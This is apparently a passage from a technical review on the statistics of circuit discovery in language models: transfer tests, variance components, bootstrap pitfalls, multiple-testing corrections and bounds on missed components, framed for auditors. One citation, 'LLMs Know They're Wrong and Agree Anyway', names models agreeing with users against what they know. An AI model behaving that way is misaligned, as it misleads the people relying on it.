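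They treat the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction as their best evidence for different mechanisms. Three come from replacing names with letters, one in each of the three models. A fourth, in Llama, compares prompts with three names to prompts with an extra sentence. The remaining three compare questions about the last box with questions about an earlier one.

The failures vary in size, however. The losses were substantial in GPT-2 small, where the circuit for names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit, and the circuit for letters had 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Qwen's circuit for the eighth box also failed on the fourth, but it scored 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit, a difference barely above the threshold. The faithfulness values are therefore more useful to an auditor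 than the number of failures.

Measuring the overlap between circuits would have been a poor substitute for this test. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Even circuits from two halves of the same variant's data had an overlap of only 0.58.

### Grouping examples by their attribution patterns

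A report by contrast type assumes that the researcher knows which types to separate. Rai and colleagues propose letting the model's own activity suggest the groups:

1. Score every edge on each example separately, without averaging.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
3. Compress these lists of edges to 20 dimensions and cluster them, so that examples with similar edges end up together.
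4. Run the ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

This worked well on mixtures of several tasks. In all three models, every cluster contained examples from only one task, although the method never saw the task labels. In GPT-2 small, the method divided sequence completion and indirect object identification into seven clusters. The circuits from each task's clusters were close to useless on almost all of the other task's examples. Random groups of the same sizes gave circuits that worked about equally well on all examples.

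Within a single task, the results were weaker. The rule for choosing the number of clusters gave a median of ten when there were only two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues set the correct number themselves. For the seven pairs without transfer, 87–100% of the examples then fell into clusters dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, the cluster circuits clearly divided the two variants between them, and a fifth pair showed a weaker division. Random groups also produced a division in two of the seven. For pairs with transfer in at least one direction, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups.

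A clean cluster doesn't establish a separate mechanism. In Llama, 199 of 200 prompts with the simplest repeated pattern formed their own cluster, yet the circuits for all three sequence-completion patterns transferred to one another. Any errors in the edge scores also carry over into the clusters, and someone still has to work out what the examples in a cluster have in common. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses and check them by testing the circuits. An auditor can therefore use clustering to propose new columns for the report, but not to fill them in.

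### Can a list of templates ever be complete?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that it is hopeless to report a column for every wording of a prompt, which may be necessary if circuits depend on wording. They studied subject-verb agreement, where a singular subject such as "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb, and the corrupted input has a plural subject. They used their own refinement of EAP-IG to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 examples in several templates. They chose the circuit size so that faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of the ideal value of 1.

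The templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Noise in the individual circuits can't easily explain this, since it would have reduced the overlap within groups too. Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with indirect object identification and the year-completion task, and with a second model, Pythia-160M. The circuits depended on the template in every case.

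They conclude that averaging over many templates doesn't reveal *the* circuit for a task, because no single circuit exists. They argue that because people can phrase a task in endless ways, researchers can't find all the circuits or reliably predict the effect of steering a model through a known one on an unfamiliar template. They also found no strong evidence that training a model with sparse connections solves this problem by forcing it to use one circuit for all templates.

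The alternative is to study one template, or one family of similar prompts, at a time instead of looking for a circuit for the whole task. Franco and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found that circuits for individual prompts in indirect object identification cluster into recurring families. Rai and colleagues describe them as advocating circuits for specific prompts, along with representative ones.

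The disagreement depends on whether the number of circuits grows with the number of templates. It need not, even if the templates are endless, and Wu and colleagues themselves found only two clearly separated groups for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. A few circuits could cover a task if new templates keep falling into known groups, but the pessimistic conclusion is right if they keep producing new groups. A researcher can check this by testing the existing circuits on each new template before searching for another circuit. Auditing a product that always uses the same prompt format is easier, because the relevant templates are known in advance.

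### Different edges, same computation?

Results for different contrasts may list different edges and still describe a single mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) searched for several circuits for the same task, penalising each new circuit for overlapping with the others. It found circuits that had little in common but were all faithful, sparse and complete. Circuits can therefore overlap little even when the inputs don't change.

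*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests the same possibility by changing the inputs but not the task. The model reads five words, then a target word, then ten other words. It then reads the first five again and has to produce the target. In four conditions, the study drew the words from a single frequency band, ranging from rare to common in the model's training data. The fifth condition mixed the bands. The study ran ACDC, the automatic circuit search, three times per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

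The circuits seemed to specialise when compared by their edges. Overlap was slightly higher between two circuits from the same band than between two from different bands. The difference was 0.013 to 0.032 and was statistically reliable in every model. In the largest model, only 15.4% of all the edges found appeared in all five conditions.

The study then tested whether the edges found in only one band did anything special for that band. It started from a core of edges common to all five conditions, added one band's own edges, and measured how much accuracy rose on each band:

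transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the band's own inputs

A transfer efficiency near 1 means that the added edges help on all contrast types, while a value near 0 means that they help only on the type where the search found them. In the toy model, the circuits for N and T both include B. Adding A raises faithfulness from 0.43 to 1 when N changes but has no effect on the other contrast types, so its transfer efficiency is 0. In the Pythia models, transfer efficiency ranged from 81% in the smallest to 97% in the largest. Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

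Other results agree with this. In all but the smallest model, edges shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable across bands. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the study trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the tests found differences in both structure and function.

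These results don't rule out very small differences between bands, or differences at individual token positions. A band's own edges helped slightly more on that band, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage largely disappeared under zero ablation, but that check is weak because zero ablation also reduced the larger models to near chance. More importantly, the study varied how common the words were, not the template, so its main finding can't be extended to the two template groups in GPT-2 small without further tests.

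A researcher could run each group's circuit on the other group's templates, with every edge outside the circuit patched, to decide that case. If both circuits still work, the model has two interchangeable routes, and the difference in edges is weak evidence of how it treats the templates. If they fail, the researcher can add one group's edges to the other group's circuit and compare the gains on both sets of templates. Gains on only one set would show that the added edges matter specifically for those templates. Repeating the circuit search within each group would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

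Patching individual edges is important in this test. Many evaluations leave all of a component's outgoing edges intact if any of its edges is in the circuit. In the Pythia models, this more lenient method raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit could seem to transfer because of edges it doesn't contain.

A failed transfer would still not prove that the model uses two different algorithms, because the model could use two copies of one algorithm, in different heads, for different templates. An auditor deciding which components to monitor would need to list both copies anyway. By this standard, Rai and colleagues have stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than the template groups alone provide, because their circuits for names and letters fail on each other's prompts.

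### Safety verdicts from text and images

In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) asked three models that process images and text whether a picture and a question were safe together, when neither was dangerous alone. They used separate text and image contrasts. In the 57 text contrasts, the picture stayed the same and one item in the question changed, for instance from standing "behind" a railing to standing "beyond" it. In the 60 image contrasts, the question stayed the same and the picture changed, for instance at a pedestrian crossing.

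They patched the residual stream one layer at a time, in both directions between the safe and unsafe inputs, and measured how far the verdict moved towards the other input's verdict. They analysed the two contrast types separately and found the same pattern for both in all three models. Patching shifted the verdict at the changed word or the edited part of the picture in earlier layers, and at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, in later layers.

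Part of this agreement follows from the method. In a text contrast, the inputs initially differ only in the changed word, so patching that word early enough must change the verdict. After the last layer, the answer depends only on the last token, so patching that token must also change the verdict. The depth at which influence passes from the changed input to the last token is more informative, and a report by contrast type should give it separately for text and images.

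The contrasts are also limited as evidence about safety. The patching analysis included only pairs in which the model judged both inputs correctly, so it doesn't show where the process goes wrong when a model misses a danger. The image contrasts are less controlled than the text contrasts because 46 of the 60 image pairs also differ outside the marked region.

For each pair, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also averaged the difference between safe and unsafe activations at the last token over all the other pairs of the same type. Adding or subtracting this average in later layers shifted the verdict about as much as patching did, so part of the signal is common to different dangers. They computed the averages separately for text and images. Applying the text average to the image contrasts, and vice versa, would be equivalent to the transfer table. It would test whether the models represent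 a danger in the same way when text reveals it as when an image does.

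## How much of the variation between results is noise?

A component's measured effect can differ between two contrast types because the network processes them differently, or only because the researcher sampled different sentences for each. If researchers estimate how much of the variation comes from each source, they can work out what kind of data to collect and how much of the variation it would remove.

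### Three sources of variation

Suppose a researcher patches one component with K contrast types on n clean inputs and applies every type to every input. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The effect for type i and clean input j is

S_ij = μ + c_i + x_j + ε_ij

Here μ is the average effect over the whole contrast family, c_i is how far type i moves the effect from that average, and x_j is how far clean input j moves it. The residual ε_ij combines the effects of incidental details, such as which new name the researcher drew, with any interaction between the type and the clean input. It contains no measurement error, because repeating a patching run gives the same number. One contrast per combination can't separate the incidental effects from the interaction, a limit that *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) acknowledges for its own crossed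 design. Several corrupted inputs per combination would separate them.

If the three parts vary independently, the average of all nK effects has the variance

Var = σ_c²/K + σ_x²/n + σ_ε²/(nK)

where σ_c², σ_x² and σ_ε² are the variances of the type, clean-input and residual parts. The next table uses variances of 1, 1 and 4 and divides 1,000 patches in different ways.

| Types (K) | Clean inputs (n) | From types | From clean inputs | Residual | Total variance |
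|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.506 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.114 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.004 | 0.506 |

With two types, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the types, and adding clean inputs can't reduce that part. For a fixed number of patches, the variance is lowest when K/n = σ_c²/σ_x², here about 32 types and 32 clean inputs.

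*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found a similar imbalance in measurements with linear probes, which involve no patching. It varied both the test items and the prompt text around them, called wrappers. It then estimated reliability, the share of the variation between models' average scores that reflects stable differences between the models. Reliability would reach only 0.021 with unlimited items, but 0.541 with unlimited wrappers.

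The study made its 36 wrappers by crossing two sets of six. Treating them as 36 independent draws raised the estimated reliability from 0.257 to 0.629. The same overcounting occurs if a patching study combines six templates with six ways of changing a name and treats the combinations as 36 independent contrast types.

### Are the contrast types a random sample?

The formula treats the K types as a random sample from a wider population. Researchers usually pick types by hand, because earlier papers used them or because they are easy to generate, so σ_c²/K may understate the uncertainty about types that nobody thought of.

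If the researcher draws conclusions only about the K types in the study, the first term disappears. The design with two types then has a variance of 0.006 instead of 0.506. The same 1,000 patches can therefore support a precise conclusion about those two contrast types but only a very vague one about contrast types in general.

The types also have to measure the same thing for their average to be useful. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explicitly requires this of prompt variants, which must keep the task, the answer format and the scoring the same. Different wordings of a name swap could meet this condition, but flipping N and flipping T in the toy model could not, because they test different attributes. A researcher should report those two results separately.

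### Estimating the variances

A researcher can estimate all three variances from the table of effects by analysis of variance. A mean square measures how much the averages for each type, or for each clean input, differ from one another. These are the expected values:

| Mean square | Expected value | With K = 25 and n = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Between contrast types | σ_ε² + nσ_c² | 44 |
| Between clean inputs | σ_ε² + Kσ_x² | 29 |
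| Residual | σ_ε² | 4 |

Solving these gives σ_c² = (44 − 4)/40 = 1 and σ_x² = (29 − 4)/25 = 1. In a real sample the subtraction can give a negative number, which researchers usually report as zero.

Two types are too few to estimate the variation between types. If the effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the expected mean square between types runs from 0.2 to about 1,000 times the observed value with two types, and from 0.6 to 1.9 times with 25.

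A crossed design also helps with comparisons between types, because the x_j terms cancel in the difference between two types that share their clean inputs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends such paired differences whenever a study reuses the same items. But using new clean inputs for every type gives a more precise overall average. With 25 types and 40 new inputs for each, the variance in the example falls from 0.069 to 0.045.

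### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with new data by drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. From a dataset of N contrasts, draw N at random with replacement, so that some occur several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute the result, which can be one average effect or a whole circuit.
3. Repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as an interval.

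In a crossed design, the researcher has to resample whole types and whole clean inputs. For the design with two types, resampling the 1,000 patches as if they were independent would give a variance of about 0.0055 instead of the true 0.506, making the interval nearly ten times too narrow. Even the correct procedure can't give a reliable interval for that design, because every resample contains either both types or one of them twice.

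A mistake in the formula can have a similar effect. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), a paper on selecting edges for circuits, keeps an edge only if a bootstrap interval shows that its score has a consistent sign. The interval is

μ_e ± z σ_e/√τ

where μ_e and σ_e are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's score across τ bootstrap runs. But σ_e already estimates the standard error of the score. Dividing it by √τ gives the precision of the bootstrap's own average, which improves with every extra run even if the dataset stays the same. With 100 runs, the interval is ten times narrower than one that reflects the limited data. The filter may still remove some unstable edges, but it isn't a 95% test of their signs.

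### How stable are circuits?

Méloux and colleagues compared exact patching with edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates an edge's effect by multiplying its change in activation by a gradient. The standard deviation of the exact effects was often about half their mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise to variation that was already large.

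If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 contrasts would reduce the standard error to about 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to show that an edge matters, but often not precise enough to rank it. Suppose two edges have true averages of 1.00 and 1.05, and only one of them can enter the circuit. If their errors are independent, the weaker edge will rank higher in more than a third of samples. A circuit search in GPT-2 small has to place its cutoff among 32,491 edges.

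Méloux and colleagues measured the consequences by repeating whole circuit searches on 100 bootstrap resamples, on new datasets from the same generators, and on paraphrased prompts. They used EAP-IG, the more refined gradient method, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The last column averages their figures for each model and task, excluding subject-verb agreement because they did not paraphrase its prompts.

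| What changed | Mean Jaccard overlap as reported | Without subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues read the higher overlaps in the other rows as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar if nothing else changed. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, the circuit's prediction differed from the model's on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap runs and on 15% with new datasets. The rows probably differ in more than the type of resampling, so they are only weak evidence that paraphrasing matters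 less than sampling.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small met this standard, and there every resample gave the same circuit. The standard is very strict for small circuits, since two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of only 5/7, or 0.71. It also gives an edge that barely passed the cutoff the same weight as the most important one, and Méloux and colleagues concede that a circuit's core could be stable while its other edges vary.

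Some of their own results support this. They ran 330 searches in GPT-2 small on the year-completion task, varying the data and several settings at once. Only 464 edges appeared in any circuit. About 44 of those appeared in at least half of the circuits, and one appeared in 91.5%.

Resampling also can't show whether the circuit depends on how inputs are corrupted, since every resample uses the same corruption rule. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend varying that rule too, as they did by changing the amplitude of Gaussian noise, and reporting how the circuit changes.

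The documentation of *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for circuit research, describes circuits from EAP and two of its refinements as highly stable across resamples. Other work has found gradient methods unstable, but both descriptions could be right for the cases they are based on, because stability varied greatly between tasks in the study by Méloux and colleagues.

### Less noise from a better approximation

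Wu and colleagues traced part of the instability to the formula that EAP-IG uses. The method moves the model's input from the corrupted to the clean version in small steps and records the gradient at each step. In simplified notation, with g_k as the gradient of the output measure at step k and a_k as the edge's activation, the score over m steps is

EAP-IG score = (a_m − a_0) × average of the g_k

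This gives every step the same weight, even though the activation may hardly move in some steps and change rapidly in others. Wu and colleagues instead use conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step:

conductance = sum of g_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

For example, a model might have two branches and an input t that goes from 0 to 1. The first branch has the activation a = t² and adds a² to the output. The second has the activation b = t and adds 0.8b.

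| Branch | Actual change in output | EAP-IG score | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

EAP-IG ranks the second branch first, although patching the first branch would change the output more. Wu and colleagues proved that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, as it is here, and that EAP-IG doesn't always do so.

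They then tested stability in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each template in three tasks, they drew four subsets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. With conductance, the circuits overlapped more or about as much, at similar faithfulness and with a similar amount of computation. The theorem doesn't guarantee lower variance, so the evidence for it comes from these experiments. A better formula can remove only the noise that the approximation adds, not the variation in the exact effects or the differences between templates that Wu and colleagues found.

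They also explain that faithfulness can vary widely between examples because its denominator, the full model's change in output between the corrupted and clean inputs, can be close to zero. If the circuit misses this change by 0.3, its faithfulness is off by 0.1 when the change is 3, but by 30 when it is 0.01. In one example, the error was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. Such extreme values mostly came from examples where the full model's output had hardly changed, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller there. Averaging faithfulness over single examples can therefore give an auditor a result dominated by those where the full model's output changed least.

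### Variation between reasonable methods

Resampling the data measures the uncertainty of one method, but two competent researchers may choose different methods. Mahale (2026, *Explanation Multiplicity*) tested how much that choice matters for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main experiment and took every option from published code. The options covered the search objective, the ablation method, the distribution of corrupted inputs, the evaluation metric, the threshold for circuit size, the prompt variant and the random seed.

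A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. The claim states whether the important components are mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Of 15,840 combinations of options, 7,561 gave a claim. The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs of these combinations. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the important components are mainly in early layers and the circuit is distributed. The next most common (28.5%) was that they are mainly in late layers and the circuit is sparse.

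Mahale then recalculated the disagreement for pairs that had one option in common.

| Option held fixed | Reduction in disagreement, from 0.732 |
|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 0.138 |
| Ablation method | 0.030 |
| Search objective | 0.030 |
| Size threshold | 0.025 |
| Distribution of corrupted inputs | 0.022 |
| Prompt variant | 0.008 |
| Random seed | 0.001 |

The seed determined which prompts the search used, so sampling noise barely affected the claims. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were unstable, which is compatible with this result because many edges can change without moving the circuit from early to late layers.

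In a second analysis, the interaction between ablation method and corruption distribution explained 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size, so the small figure for corrupted inputs may understate their effect. If a distribution gives large circuits under one ablation method and small ones under another, the size can still vary with the method when only the distribution is fixed. The single-option figures don't measure the effect of fixing both. The interaction term may also include the distribution's own effect, since only five of the seven ablation methods use corrupted inputs.

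Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the claims differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Size also affects the median overlap between circuits, which was 4%. In about 18% of all pairs, one circuit has 10 edges and the other has 10,000, so they can't overlap by more than 0.1%.

Mahale's circuits differed in behavior too. They agreed 60% of the time on whether an example came out right, hardly more than chance would produce given how often each circuit was right. In other cases, different circuits may still compute the same thing, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found for words of different frequency.

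The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but not yet run it. The size rule rejected 52.3% of all combinations, but only 0.3% of those using one metric and 78% of those using another. As a result, more than half of the remaining circuits used the same metric. The 73.2% figure describes this grid of options, which includes choices regardless of how many researchers would make them, so it can't be read as the chance that two real auditors would disagree.

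### False positives among many tests

Patching many components with many contrast types also produces some statistically significant results by chance. If m components have no average effect and a researcher tests each at significance level α, the expected number of false positives is m × α. Testing the 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small with 25 contrast types takes 3,900 tests, so about 195 would be significant at the 5% level even if no component had an effect.

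The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The false discovery rate is a less strict target that *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends for exploratory work. It is the expected share of false findings among all findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that satisfies

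p_(k) ≤ kα/m

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests, and accepts that result and all those before it. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030 and five above 0.1. Without correction, five are significant at the 5% level. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four, because 0.018 is below 4 × 0.05/10 = 0.020, but 0.030 is above 5 × 0.05/10 = 0.025 and the remaining p-values are also above their thresholds. Bonferroni accepts only the first, because it uses a threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005 for every test.

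*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied the correction to 18 tests across six models and three kinds of intervention. All six activation-patching results remained significant. The correction accounts only for the tests included in it, so a researcher who tried 25 contrast types and reported the best three has to correct for all 25.

No correction can fix p-values that were wrong to begin with. In the design with two contrast types and 500 clean inputs, a test that treats the 1,000 patches as independent would give a significant result more than 80% of the time for a component whose average effect over the population of types is zero.

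The p-values also need a fine enough resolution. If a researcher compares each observed effect with B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). With 3,900 tests, a single isolated finding could pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure only if B were at least 77,999. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), which studies how a model chooses among many options, found that bootstrap p-values were too coarse for this reason and produced 13 discoveries on pure noise.

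The same study shows that a statistically significant effect may be real but irrelevant. At points in the text where there was no decision to make, Benjamini–Hochberg still flagged 591 of 1,600 heads as significant. These heads made the model's distribution over answer letters sharper or flatter everywhere, so patching them had a consistent effect that was unrelated to the decision. The study therefore used these points as a control for the effects measured at real decisions. Other patching experiments can use contrasts that change something irrelevant to the task as controls.

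### An early test with false discovery control

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, brought false discovery control to a related problem, finding which parts of an input matter for a prediction. They replaced a word or image region with a plausible alternative from a generative model and recorded how much the output fell. Their faster method needs only one replacement per feature. If a feature doesn't matter, its difference z is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative differences indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. The method selects features with z ≥ z*, choosing z* so that

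(1 + number with z ≤ −z*) / (number with z ≥ z*) ≤ α

If 40 features lie above the cutoff and 5 lie below its negative, the ratio is 6/40, or 0.15.

Burns and colleagues used this level to test 95,518 words in 1,000 film reviews and selected about 4% of the words. If the guarantee held, at most about 570 of these roughly 3,800 words would be false findings on average. The guarantee strictly requires the features to be independent, and words in a review are not. In simulations with a target of 0.2, the measured false discovery rate exceeded the target in only one setting, where it was 0.212.

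A test can have a low false discovery rate and still miss most of the important features. One simulated model, like component B in the toy model, used a feature only if its partner also had a large value. When features were correlated, the two methods that Burns and colleagues proposed found between 0% and 2.5% of the important features in this model, compared with at least 60% in a neural network. Correcting positive findings therefore does not bound what the test missed.

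The correction also does not protect against a bad replacement. In a picture of an airship, the method selected an empty patch of sky because the generated replacement looked unrealistic and lowered the model's confidence from 97% to 81%.

The approach also applies to components if activations from randomly drawn inputs replace the generated words. Patching effects aren't independent either, since all components share the same contrasts. Benjamini–Hochberg is valid under some forms of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence, but its thresholds are about nine times stricter for 3,900 tests.

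Burns and colleagues also warn of the winner's curse, in which an effect that a researcher selects because it is large is probably an overestimate. Among 156 components with no true effect and a standard error of 0.1, the largest estimate would typically be almost 0.3 in size. Retesting the selected components on new contrasts, as with the maximum effect, removes this bias.

The standard procedures assume that the researcher fixes the list of tests in advance, but auditors often add contrasts after seeing the first results. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that controls the false discovery rate even when the number of hypotheses depends on the data, in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. They designed it for finding patterns in generative models' behavior, and nobody has yet established a comparable standard for circuits. *High-Dimensional Statistics*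 (2026), a review of open problems, lists multiple-testing methods for circuit validation among the contributions statisticians could still make.

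## How many contrasts, and how varied, are needed to bound what was missed?

A long run of null results can put an upper bound on how often a missed component matters, if the researcher drew the contrasts at random from a known family. False discovery control does not provide this bound.

### The basic bound

Let p again be the share of contrasts in the family that reveal a component, meaning that its effect exceeds the detection threshold. A random contrast fails to reveal the component with probability 1 − p, so n independent contrasts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n.

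If p were large, n null results in a row would be unlikely. Setting the probability of such a run equal to δ and solving for p gives an upper limit with confidence 1 − δ:

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and large n, the limit is approximately −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Contrasts without an effect | Upper limit on p (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
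| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

In the toy model, component B had a p of 1% when one contrast in 100 flipped T and the rest flipped N. A researcher who drew 100 contrasts from that family would miss B 37% of the time. With 299 contrasts, this falls to just under 5%.

The 95% describes the procedure. If p is 1% or more, at most 5% of studies with 299 contrasts will find nothing. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that p is below 1%. That probability also depends on what the researcher believed beforehand. A researcher who initially considered every value of p equally likely would put it at 95% after 298 null results, but one who suspected a rare hidden mechanism would need more.

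The bound limits how often a component matters, but not how large its effect is when it does. Suppose one contrast in 1,000 reveals a component, and the clean inputs resemble real use. A product that handles a million prompts a day would use the component on at least 1,000 of them, on average, and its effect on those prompts could be large.

An auditor usually wants to rule out a miss anywhere in the network. With m components, the Bonferroni correction replaces δ with δ/m, so the number of contrasts is

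n = ln(δ/m) / ln(1 − p)

Bounding p below 1% for all 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small takes 801 contrasts. Doing the same for the 32,491 edges in Mahale's version of its graph, which has separate edges into each head's queries, keys and values, takes 1,332. The same contrasts can be used for every part of the network, so 208 times as many parts require only 1.7 times as many contrasts. The number of patching runs still grows in proportion to the number of parts.

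### Missed effects and similar contrasts

The bound assumes that the researcher notices every revealing contrast. Exact patching satisfies this by definition. Gradient approximations such as EAP don't, because they can underestimate an effect that exceeds the threshold. If a method notices a revealing contrast with probability s, each draw reveals the component with probability s × p, and the limit becomes

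p ≤ (1 − δ^(1/n)) / s

With s = 0.5, it takes 598 contrasts to bound p below 1% for one component. This correction works only if the method fails at random. If an approximation always gives a certain component a score near zero, s is 0 for that component and more contrasts won't help.

The bound also assumes independent draws. Sentences from one template tend to give similar results, so they contain less information than the same number of sentences from different templates. The usual correction is the effective sample size:

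n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of contrasts per template, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two contrasts from the same template. With 1,000 contrasts from 10 templates and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so the contrasts are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. The limit on p for one component rises from 0.3% to about 14%. More contrasts from the same 10 templates can't raise n_eff above 20. Spreading the 1,000 contrasts over 100 templates raises n_eff to 182 and lowers the limit to 1.6%.

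This formula is exact for the precision of an average but only a rough guide for a null result. If the share of revealing contrasts follows a beta distribution across templates, a common model for such data, the limit in the first example is about 6% instead of 14%. In the worst case, a component responds to either all the contrasts from a template or none. Each template then counts as a single draw, and 10 templates give a limit of 26%.

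A researcher can't tell from the null results which case applies, because a component without visible effects provides no data on how its effects are correlated. The researcher has to estimate ρ from other components or count each template once. Counting each template once seems sensible, given that Wu and colleagues found groups of templates whose circuits share almost no edges. The same reasoning applies to clean inputs reused with many corrupted inputs.

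### Contrasts outside the family

A researcher who samples from a family of English sentences learns nothing about French ones. If a share u of real use lies outside the family, a component could matter in all of it, so the limit for real use is

p_use ≤ (1 − u) × p_family + u

where p_family is the limit from the sample. No number of contrasts from the same family can bring this below u.

Researchers often narrow the family without intending to. When testing whether activations represent a particular variable, Mueller and colleagues removed every example where the model answered the clean or the corrupted input wrongly. Gemma-2 2B gets only 65% of their addition problems right, so this filter excludes at least a third of its clean inputs. A component that shows no effect on the remaining examples could still have a large effect when the model makes a mistake.

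The next table starts with 1,000 contrasts and adds the corrections one at a time.

| Added assumption | Upper limit on p (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| One component, independent contrasts, perfect detection | 0.30% |
| Any of 156 components | 0.80% |
| The method notices 80% of revealing contrasts | 1.0% |
| The contrasts come from 100 templates, with a correlation of 0.5 | 5.4% |
| 2% of real use lies outside the family | 7.3% |

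Here, the similarity between contrasts weakens the bound most. Writing 900 more templates would help far more than writing another 9,000 sentences from the existing templates.

None of these corrections covers redundant components, which can take part in the behaviour even if p is 0.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

Many components could each have a very small p and still matter together. For instance, if 40 unseen components each have the largest effect on 0.05% of contrasts, together they account for 2% of contrasts. Good–Turing estimation approximates this total from the number of components seen only once.

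Suppose a researcher records which head has the largest effect on each of 200 contrasts:

| Heads | Contrasts on which each had the largest effect |
|---|---|
| H1 | 96 |
| H2 | 61 |
| H3 | 28 |
| H4 | 7 |
| H5 and H6 | 2 each |
| H7, H8, H9 and H10 | 1 each |

Let f₁ be the number of heads seen exactly once. The estimated probability that the next contrast reveals a new head is

f₁/n = 4/200 = 2%

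so the researcher can expect to need about 50 more contrasts to find one.

To see why this works, let qᵢ be the probability that head i has the largest effect on a random contrast. The expected number of heads seen exactly once in n contrasts is the sum of n × qᵢ × (1 − qᵢ)^(n−1) over all heads. Dividing by n gives the sum of qᵢ × (1 − qᵢ)^(n−1), which is the probability that the nth contrast reveals a head that the previous n − 1 missed.

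The same table gives a rough idea of what further sampling would achieve. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, uses formulas from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a sample has missed. If f₂ is the number of heads seen exactly twice, the estimated number of unseen heads is

f₁²/(2f₂) = 16/4 = 4

Another 200 contrasts should then reveal between two and three of these four, and the chance that the next contrast reveals a new head should fall from 2% to about 0.7%. Estimates from so few rare heads are very uncertain. When no head occurs exactly once, the estimated chance of a new one is zero, even though some may remain unseen.

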